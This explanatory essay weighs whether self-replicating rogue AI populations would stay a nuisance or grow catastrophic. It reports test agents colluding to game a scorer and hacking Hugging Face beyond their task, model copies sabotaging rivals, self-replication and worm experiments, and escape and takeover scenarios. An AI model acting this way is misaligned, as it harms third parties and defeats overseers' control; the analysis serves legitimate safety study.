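# Would rogue AI populations stay a nuisance or become a catastrophic threat?

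## What a rogue AI population is and what the dispute is about

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that keep themselves running, copy themselves and gather resources with no human in charge. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that takes many steps by itself, such as writing and running code, browsing the web and logging in to other computers. The central ability is autonomous replication, which means that an AI system can set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much harm such a population would do.

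Some expect a rogue AI population to resemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that take orders from an attacker. Botnets cost money every year and never quite go away, but societies live with them. On this nuisance view, a rogue population would stay bearable because it would lack frontier compute, the very large data-center capacity that companies need to train the most capable models (frontier models) or run them at scale. On the growth view, a population that survived would gain in number, wealth and ability until it could cause a catastrophe. On the complication view, rogue populations matter mainly as a warning, or because they would make other dangers from AI worse.

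### What counts as a rogue population

In 2026, companies and journalists used "rogue AI" to mean several things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. An agent breaks in when it enters a computer system without authorization, and breaks out when it leaves the closed environment its developers are running it in. Both had happened by October 2026, when Sourbut wrote that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

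That summer, three of the largest AI companies admitted within a fortnight that their models had entered someone else's systems, according to Furze's *Rogue AI*. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which two models tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source software project. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a breakout by an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The agent met one part of the definition because mining cryptocurrency is a way of gathering resources. To found a population, it would also have had to copy itself and keep the copies running where its developers could not switch them off.

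A criminal's AI tool also falls outside the definition, in this case because someone controls it. Furze mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Such a swarm isn't rogue as long as a person directs it and collects what it steals, even if that person does little from hour to hour.

A rogue population can be hard to distinguish from agents that an attacker controls. In an attack that Krebs on Security (2026) described in March, hidden instructions to an AI coding assistant led to thousands of computers running OpenClaw, an AI agent, with full access to the machine and without the owner's consent. An attacker's software had put these agents there, but they would have become a rogue population if they had gone on to copy themselves after the attacker lost control. Whether agents are a rogue population depends on who controls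 them now, and such a population could begin with a theft, an accident or a deliberate release.

The definition also doesn't require the agents to have wishes of their own. Several experts objected to the word "rogue" in 2026 because it suggests that they do. A cyber security expert said in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, "Capability is not the same thing as intent". *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who told the Associated Press that the agents in the year's best-known incident "did exactly what they were trained to do". The objection is fair against headlines about machines that long for freedom. It has less force against the idea of a rogue population, because software that copies itself across the internet to carry out an outdated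 human instruction is still out of control.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", which may be inside or outside an AI company. In an internal rogue deployment, AI agents run on the company's own computers without its knowledge or control. They would have frontier compute from the first day, whereas a population on the internet would have to rent, earn or steal every machine it used. The dispute is chiefly about populations on the internet.

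### Training, inference and open weights

Much of the argument depends on the difference between training an AI model and running one. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes a very large data center. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy of the file has the model.

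Running a model is called inference. A computer loads the model's weights, takes in a request and calculates an answer, which requires far less hardware than training. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a mid-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its weights fill about 119 gigabytes, and it runs on two high-end Nvidia chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Smaller Qwen models run on one older chip for $1 to $2 an hour. But Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, told Live Science in 2026 that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so many resources.

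An open-weight model, such as Qwen, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers send requests to them. A population built on such a closed model would first have to steal the weights and then find machines big enough to run them. A population built on an open-weight model would not have to steal weights, but it would have a capability lag, which is the time by which the best model it can run trails the frontier. Safety training gives limited protection for open-weight models because anyone with the weights can remove it by further training.

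### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The closest real event to a rogue population took place on OpenAI's own computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

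On July 8 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves success. An estimated 30 to 40% of the targets were unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so they noticed other agents, from which OpenAI had meant to isolate them. One agent set up an unsanctioned message board that evening, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13 about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

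The agents worked out the correct flags within hours but did not submit them. Because they had read the ExploitGym paper, they assumed an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had reached a flag by a forbidden route. OpenAI had apparently never built that check, so submitting the flags would have worked. The agents instead used the board to research how to fool the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of work assignments, and others took on experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the test because the results would help the other agents.

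The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn from them how the scorer worked. This seems to have mattered more to them than finding answers. On July 11 they became able to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 active on the board in that phase, more than 90% joined, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

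This account's head counts are more reliable than its story of who did what and why. The counts come from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators estimate cover over 90% of what the agents did on the board. To piece together the story, Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on one of the two models involved in the attack. Their inquiry also stopped at July 13, but the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

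Even so, the swarm was clearly not a self-sustaining population. It grew because OpenAI started more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, not because agents copied themselves. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, within budgets OpenAI had set, and had no income to pay for other machines. Activity fell after a large share of the runs ended early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators could identify. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many stopped then, but no agent continued elsewhere in a way that sustained the attack. The weights probably stayed where they were too. *but have the weights left the server*, on the forum LessWrong, argues this on the assumption that OpenAI keeps the systems holding the weights separate from those the agents could reach.

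The swarm did behave like something longer-lived in one respect, because one agent passed plans and know-how to another. The board's founder gave its notes to an agent that started about ten hours later, and that agent became its designated successor and the main organizer. But the agents never secured machines of their own to keep running on.

### What replication tests have shown

Tests of the missing step, copying, have moved quickly. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, split autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing them on new computers and persisting there. The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. But the models struggled with identity checks and with setting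 up lasting copies, and none posed a credible threat of self-replication at that time. RepliBench scored the parts separately, but in May 2026 Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested hacking and copying in one run. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it up. Excluding runs in which a model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% over a similar period. A small open-weight Qwen model also reached 33%. In a separate trial, after a single initial instruction, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

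Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it did not refuse, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. The later jump to 81% therefore reflects greater skill at the systems work of moving and starting a large model, which had held earlier models back. It reflects hardly any improvement in hacking targets as easy as these.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defenses that a company would normally run. Each also had chips able to run the model, which few servers on the internet have, and the researchers gave the agents the address. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines in the wild is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead of copying themselves. A run counted as a success as soon as the copy answered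 a request, so the test did not measure whether a copy could persist for months while administrators looked for it. A year earlier, RepliBench had found that persistence was one of the models' weak points.

The models in these runs were also following instructions to replicate, and the evidence that a model would start to do so unasked is weaker. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", which is a strong hint to do so. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It would be unwise to rely on this for long, because one model is enough to start a population and a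 person can tell it to replicate.

Yet the companies have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their own rules. Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

### Whether such a population exists yet

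No public account up to the end of November 2026 describes a self-sustaining rogue population. On November 30 Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into four kinds: agents that exploited weak containment, as in the Hugging Face case; a wrongly configured evaluation; misplaced trust between a coding tool and its host computer; and a controlled study. None of them is a population living on its own resources. In October IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026) relayed a warning from Anthropic researchers that small models might soon spread across poorly secured household devices, but noted that current systems were still unreliable at it. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, also treated self-replication as a near-future development, and Anthropic's chief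 executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. A population that hid well could exist without any report of it, but no one has produced evidence of one, and all claims about how it would behave are forecasts.

### Growth and danger

The forecasts differ on whether a population that survives would grow and on whether growth would make it dangerous. People often treat these two questions as one.

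A rogue population grows in number only if each copy, on average, sets up more than one lasting successor before someone shuts it down. In the Palisade experiment, a copy needed 30 to 60 minutes to make another. At that rate, a copy whose host took ten days to notice it, the typical detection time for companies that Air and colleagues cite, could in principle produce between 240 and 480 others. That range is unrealistic because it assumes that every attempt works and that suitable machines never run out. It does show that copying speed is unlikely to limit a population's growth, and that the supply of machines, the money to rent them and the response of defenders deserve more attention. Growth in wealth and ability depends on other conditions. For example, more copies of a weak model provide more labor but do not make the model stronger.

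The danger a rogue population poses depends on more than its size. A botnet can spread to many computers and still do little beyond sending spam and knocking websites offline, while a small population running a very capable model might do serious harm without growing. Someone who holds the nuisance view can therefore argue either that a population would not grow, or that it would grow but could not use its size to kill people or disable a government. The growth view is right only if a population could do both. The complication view does not depend on either, because even a small, short-lived outbreak might serve as a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that could move people to act against a larger danger.

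"Dangerous" also needs a scale, and four levels of harm are enough to keep the positions apart:

- Nuisance: losses that a society absorbs.
- Disaster: thousands of people dead, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.
- Catastrophe: millions dead, or a state disabled.
- Takeover: a lasting loss of human control.

The boundary between nuisance and disaster is the least clear, because societies can absorb large losses that are spread out. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from today's cybercrime, viruses and phishing at trillions of dollars a year and still calls it "largely manageable". A rogue population could add hundreds of billions of dollars to that over some years, enough to count as a disaster in financial terms, while most people noticed only higher prices and more security checks. Deaths and the loss of a working government do not spread out in this way, and people disagree most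 sharply about whether a population that began with a few rented or stolen machines could ever cause them.

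## The case that they would remain a manageable nuisance

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, forecast that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. He had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, and estimated that such a "persistent botnet" could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Several security experts rejected the forecast within days. Their objections, which Sabin (2026) collected for the news site Axios in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, make up much of the current case for the nuisance view.

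Some of these objections concern only Amodei's forecast. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained that anyone can "assert an endless amount of science-fiction plots" without having to explain how they would happen. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's passage, which gives a date and a sum but no sequence of steps. But a rogue population could kill thousands of people without coming close to taking over the internet, so doubts about his forecast don't show that rogue AIs would remain a nuisance.

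Sabin also points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise says the test "measured a ceiling, not normal production behavior". This is a good reason not to expect the same behavior from ordinary commercial agents, but it is less reassuring about a rogue population, which could run an open-weight model without safeguards.

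### The six premises

The fullest early statement of the nuisance view's reasoning comes from the security researcher Chris Rohlf. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, considered how an AI system that copies itself would find computers and money, and why self-spreading malware had become less common. Combined with the objections from 2026, his reasoning gives an argument with six premises:

1. A rogue agent must pay for or steal every hour of computing it uses, while a botnet's hijacked devices cost its owner little.
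2. Companies that sell access to commercial models can monitor how customers use them and cut them off.
3. Open-weight models avoid that control but still need suitable hardware.
4. Defenders have better models than a rogue population would, and more copies of them.
5. Human criminals already occupy the profitable niches.
6. The internet is too varied to fall at once.

The conclusion is that a rogue population would stay small or weak, and that society could absorb the damage it did.

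The premises about paying for computing and finding hardware concern cost. Those about defenders' models, human criminals and the variety of the internet concern relative strength. The premise about cutting off access depends on companies noticing misuse and deciding to act. A cheaper chip that could run an equally good model would weaken the cost premises but not the others. The strength premises could still hold if rogue agents improved greatly, provided that defenders improved as fast. Companies could fail to notice misuse or decide not to act even if the technology stayed the same.

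### Cost

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Sabin that an AI swarm comes with "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." He said traditional botnets run on hijacked devices at little ongoing cost, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm and shut it off, and someone has to pay for the computers to run an open-weight model.

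At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, one copy of their mid-sized Qwen model would cost about $44,000 to $70,000 a year to run continuously. A thousand copies would cost $44 million to $70 million a year, while a botnet made of other people's routers and cameras has no comparable cost.

Rohlf's essay suggests that an agent could pay for its computing with freelance work or bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. A single bounty can reach tens of thousands of dollars, which he considered enough for several months of computing. Ransomware pays far more. Rohlf put the average payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which at the prices above would keep roughly 70 to 110 copies running for a year. Computing costs would therefore limit a population that lives on odd jobs much more than one that succeeds at extortion. Rohlf doubted that honest work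 could pay for training new models, though he allowed that a steady income from ransomware might in theory.

He also noted that an agent short of money could accept lower precision and accuracy to make its resources last. A poor population might then survive longer than its budget would otherwise allow, but as a weaker opponent.

The best evidence against Lee's contrast with botnets is an experiment in which AI agents stole the computing power they ran on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the model there. Weaker machines ran only the agent software and sent their queries to the stolen processors. In 15 week-long runs on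 an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20, and each new infection cost the attacker nothing.

The test network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, none ran antivirus or active firewall software, and each could reach all the others. Even so, the worm needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. Rohlf says the worms of the early internet could reach a double-digit percentage of all connected computers within hours. A worm that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it, but processors remain scarce, and the worm can attack only as fast as they can run the model. Guan and colleagues expect such worms to spread faster as hardware and models become more efficient.

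Hardware is a tighter limit for the strongest models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that fears of models spreading from country to country are "completely unrealistic" because the smartest ones need massive data centers just to run, and very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, however, describes frontier models as relatively small and states that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a computing cluster that nobody monitors. Both could be right. If few sites can host a frontier model, a rogue population using one would have little room to spread, but it could still start with only a few sites.

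### Relative strength

In October 2024, Rohlf judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model could break into other systems in real time. That reason no longer holds after the 2026 experiments by Guan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues. His arguments about defenders and the history of worms don't depend on it.

Rohlf expected AI to help defenders a great deal and attackers only marginally. He thought attackers already had the advantage, and any model that can find flaws in software can also help the software's owners fix them. The capability lag strengthens this argument, because a rogue population running last year's open-weight model would face companies running far more copies of this year's frontier models on their own computers.

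In practice, defenders can't always use the better model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried commercial models when it investigated the July attack. Its requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that a rogue population could also have downloaded. AI companies could fix this problem by giving verified defenders wider access, so it is a weak objection to the premise in the long run. The objection is stronger for the first days of an outbreak, unless defenders already have that access.

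One premise is that rogue agents would have to compete with human criminals for badly protected machines and for victims able to pay. Guan and colleagues describe cybercrime as already industrialized, and some criminals use the same models that a rogue population would. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, found that some malicious users moved to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. A criminal with such a model can open a bank account, pass an identity check and recruit accomplices. Rogue agents would also face defenses that companies built against human thieves.

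This is the weakest of the six premises. Ransomware gangs do not use up a fixed supply of victims, so newcomers might add to the total damage without displacing anyone. Human criminals also avoid some crimes because they fear prison. Rohlf concedes that this fear would not restrain an AI system: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." A rogue population could commit crimes that human gangs consider too risky, and it might face little competition in doing so.

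Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and expensive even for AI agents, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rohlf cites this variety as one reason worms have declined since the 2010s. Rohlf's other reasons include that owners now install fixes sooner, newer software is harder to exploit, and defenders have organized to neutralize outbreaks as they happen. Attackers have also come to prefer stealth, and to save valuable flaws for spying or sabotage. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two famous worms of 2017, used the same flaw, which attackers could exploit reliably only on older versions of Windows.

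Variety among systems gives less protection against AI agents than it did against those worms. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and stops where none of them works. The worm that Guan and colleagues built worked out a separate attack for each target, and it spread across Linux servers, Windows machines and household devices in the same network. It also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. However, only 44% of its individual attempts to break in succeeded, and it had particular trouble with Windows and web applications. Dhamani's objection to a simultaneous collapse of the whole internet still looks sound, but the experiment counts against the broader hope that a population able to enter one kind of system would be stuck there.

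### The will to respond

Commercial AI services are a good place for defenders to look for rogue agents. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on detecting AI systems outside human control and interviewed 14 specialists. They concluded that an agent using a frontier model has to send its requests through one of a small number of cloud providers. They consider this "inference chokepoint" the most reliable structural point of detection now available, though they have no confirmed case to test it on. They also warn that outsiders can see much less when a model runs on local machines. Cutting off commercial access would still help, because it would force a rogue population to use weaker open-weight models.

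A cloud provider could shut down a rogue agent, but it would first have to recognize that it was hosting one. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of new technologies, described to Ortutay an agent that rents outside computers. It might pay its own bills or run on the account of someone who had not noticed it. "They can't unplug you," he said of the company that built the model. A victim also may not know whom to ask for help. When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it could not say whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an open-weight one.

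Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay that the Hugging Face hack was a case of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has largely read such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Guerrero-Saade's diagnosis is more hopeful because the remedies for negligence are familiar. But it gives little support to the premise that people would have the will to stop rogue AIs, because the agents' message board stayed in use for days even though OpenAI could have stopped them at any time.

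### From limited size to limited harm

Even if all six premises are true and a rogue population stays small, it could still be large enough for some attacks. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals without anyone intending harm. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil is skeptical of scenarios in which AI exterminates humanity, but in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026) she argues that AI companies have built a tool able to take down the internet, and modern life with it.

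Proponents of the nuisance view can reply that scarce hardware limits how capable rogue AIs are, as well as how many can run. *The Closing Window* allows that AI systems could spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. Criminals and hostile states can run any open-weight model that a rogue population can, so the population would add little to the existing danger. Societies have also absorbed severe attacks before. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, which is well short of a disaster on the scale used here. Even the hundreds of billions of dollars in Amodei's forecast would be a disaster, not a catastrophe, although he expected the damage to increase as AI became more powerful.

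This reply is strong as long as models that fit on modest hardware remain weak. Earlier evaluators had dismissed single-processor models as too limited to pose a serious threat of hacking or replication, but Guan and colleagues got one to do both by giving it better supporting software. A rogue population could therefore become more dangerous without acquiring more processors.

The other gap in the argument is that defenders may not use the advantage they have. A fix for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya had been available for months before either worm struck, yet WannaCry still locked hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Ortutay reports that small companies, schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to install fixes and build defenses. An attacker with an inferior model may still succeed against such targets.

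The likely reply is that people neglect small problems because they are small. If a rogue population began to cause serious losses, insurers would demand better security, cloud companies would check their customers more carefully and governments would pay for the cleanup. These efforts would grow with the damage until they contained it. The population might then remain a nuisance without ever disappearing, much as botnets have. This argument assumes that the damage is visible early and grows more slowly than the response. A population that quietly collected machines and money while doing little harm would give nobody a reason to respond.

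## The case that they would grow into a serious threat

If a rogue population spent a year quietly collecting machines and money, it would probably be harder to remove at the end of that year than at the start. The growth view builds on this thought. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Agents that survive can spend what they earn or steal on more computing, and so on more copies.
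2. No single owner can switch all the copies off.
3. Companies keep releasing better open-weight models, so the population's ability rises even if it invents nothing.
4. Every copy can use what one copy learns.
5. Nothing stops the growth before the population is able to cause a catastrophe.

The conclusion is that the population's position improves over time unless people remove it early. The fifth premise often goes unstated, but without it a population could grow for years and then level off as a nuisance.

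### Reinvestment and sheer numbers

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, offered a test of the first premise. If a graphics processor costs $1 an hour to rent and an AI agent can continuously earn $1 an hour by itself, the result is "something like an exponential process".

An agent that earns exactly $1 an hour only breaks even, so it needs a surplus to grow. Say a copy earns $1.10 an hour and needs one day's rent, $24, to start another copy. It saves $2.40 a day and can start a second copy after ten days. If every new copy does equally well, the population doubles every ten days and passes a thousand after 100 days. But a thousand copies would compete for the same odd jobs and careless victims. Earnings per copy would fall, and growth would stop once they reached $1 an hour. Segerie also expected the number of AIs to plateau, but he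 thought they would still resemble an endemic virus that is hard to shut down.

When Segerie wrote, published evidence showed that GPT-4 could do a few of the dozen or so tasks that METR used as signs of this ability, and not reliably. Experiments by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues have since shown that agents can copy themselves onto easy targets. Neither experiment required an agent to earn money, so there is much less evidence that agents could pass Segerie's test than that they could copy themselves.

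Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that enough AIs with human-like skills and hostile aims would threaten civilization even if they were no cleverer than people. Whoever trains the first human-level model could use the same computers to run many copies of it. Karnofsky assumed that such a model would arrive around 2036, and would take 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money, rent more hardware and reach the billions.

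Because the copies start out on the developer's own computers, this calculation supports worries about an internal rogue deployment much better than worries about a population on rented or stolen machines. An appendix to the essay describes a scenario closer to the second case, in which people have deliberately kept human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI then hacks into enough servers to make a few copies, recruits some human helpers and earns money to rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading.

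That picture fits the world less well now than it did in 2022. Companies have not held AI back, and they and their customers now run agents in large numbers. A rogue population would have to compete with those agents for processors and paid work. Karnofsky's main scenario, in which people themselves create a huge number of AIs, fits the present better, but it assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity.

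### No single off switch

The second premise has the most support. Segerie pointed out that once someone releases or leaks a capable enough model, file-sharing networks will hold copies that nobody can delete. Even if every cloud company restarted its machines, someone could download the model and launch it again, or an agent could lie dormant on a private computer. Governments could not simply turn off the internet, because cities depend on it for their food supply.

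In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study behind October's warning about household devices, Zhou and Freeman (2026) described a population that would be even harder to switch off. It would run on devices like smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Each device would run a small model itself, so defenders would have no central point to shut down. In the tests, a model with 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman think such a population might grow slowly, with a doubling time of days. Even so, if it doubled every three days and nothing got in its way, it would go from one device to a million in about two months.

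No small model has yet done all of this from start to finish. Models with up to 30 billion weights completed many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, but in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes.

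In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) called Guan and colleagues' worm "a persistent, self-sufficient virus", though "persistent" is a strong word for runs that lasted only a week.

### Better models and shared lessons

According to Zhou and Freeman, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, by the end of 2026 they will be able to replicate as well as GLM-5.2 can now. A rogue population could benefit from this progress without doing any research, because it could download each new model and discard the old one.

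However, downloading a model would not give the population a lead, because security companies and criminals can download the same model on the same day. The population would gain on a hospital that has not updated its software for years, but not necessarily on a defender that also upgrades. The third premise therefore shows that the population would become more capable, but leaves open whether it would become stronger relative to defenders. Rising ability would still be dangerous, whatever defenders have, if some kinds of serious harm become possible at a fixed level of skill.

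The idea behind the fourth premise appears in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023). He argued that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, partly because it could copy itself onto many machines and combine the experience of all the copies. As evidence, he cited existing methods for training one model across many computers.

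Bengio wrote in May 2023 that AI systems dangerous enough for people to lose control of them did not yet exist, and that language models had "little or no agency". Three years later, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were assigning each other tasks and pooling their results. They shared what they had learned in written messages, which takes much less computing power than retraining a model. Other copies can learn from a message which servers have a flaw or which bank makes few checks on its customers, but a message cannot turn a weak model into a strong one.

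Bengio's essay also starts with a more dangerous AI than the growth view does. He defines a "potentially rogue" AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, then asks how someone might come to build one. A terrorist might do it on purpose, or a company might do it by accident while competing for market share. Neither route shows that a weak AI population already on the internet would become that dangerous.

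Copies also have to cooperate before they can share anything. SecurityWeek reports on an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to translate one shared program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, every copy concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts to shut down rival processes and deployed self-replicating malware against each other. The Hugging Face agents shared the same weaknesses and a common problem, the scorer, which may be why they worked together so readily. Copies each instructed to survive and spread might end up fighting over processors.

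### Amodei's forecast

The best-known recent forecast of rapid growth in the danger is Amodei's, from September 2026. He thinks a swarm with greater capabilities than the one that attacked Hugging Face, "but a similar level of *misalignment*", could have caused catastrophic damage. Given how fast AI is improving, he worries that such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a lasting botnet. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to increase if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

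The period runs from March to September 2027, counting from publication. Amodei forecasts what a swarm could do by then, but gives no probability that it will happen. His forecast is conditional and would not apply if developers reduced misalignment as quickly as capabilities rose.

He gives reasons to expect both halves of the condition to hold. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He also says that similar but less severe incidents of misalignment have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about the forecast, adds two possible cases. Suspected OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki to coordinate cheating, and one investigation blamed OpenAI agents for an attack in May on the software repository RubyGems, although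 RubyGems had not confirmed this. More incidents make it less likely that the one in July was a freak event, but they don't show whether misalignment will stay the same as models improve.

Security experts criticized the forecast partly because the essay gives no step-by-step mechanism. Sabin thinks Amodei extrapolated from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. But the agents in that investigation ran on OpenAI's computers and never obtained any of their own, so the steps from that swarm to a persistent botnet most need explaining.

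Amodei's damage figure is also high compared with another estimate. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a report hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers what would happen if frontier AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop "elite exploits". These are attacks on widely used software that spread without any user action and give the attacker extensive control. The report concludes that data-destroying worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra damage a year. That is perhaps a hundredth of Amodei's figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because the lower estimate concerns worms launched by people and draws on a survey from 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos. The report does, however, include a risk model that others can check.

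### From persistence to growth

Segerie mainly claimed that a population able to hide and resist shutdown would mark a point of no return. He put the probability that this would start an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60%. He reasoned that copies that are better at surviving leave more copies, so natural selection would spread self-preservation and the ability to compete through the population, and eventually push it toward a takeover. Bengio had described a related pressure a year earlier, but in his version people do most of the selecting by sharing the recipes for the most powerful systems.

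Segerie was less worried about the first replicating AIs, which he thought might be "very dumb" and easy enough to stop if they caused too much disruption. He guessed that the world had between six months and five years to act. More than six months have passed, and there is no public evidence of the kind of population he feared.

Segerie's argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody can fully remove it" to "it will grow". Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes a similar warning about the Palisade experiment, that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Even if that is true, the AI wouldn't necessarily become more numerous or more powerful. A population persists as long as defenders miss one copy, but it grows only if the average copy more than replaces itself. An endemic disease, Segerie's own comparison, can persist for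 centuries while each case leads on average to only one more. A dormant copy on someone's laptop also persists without earning money or doing harm.

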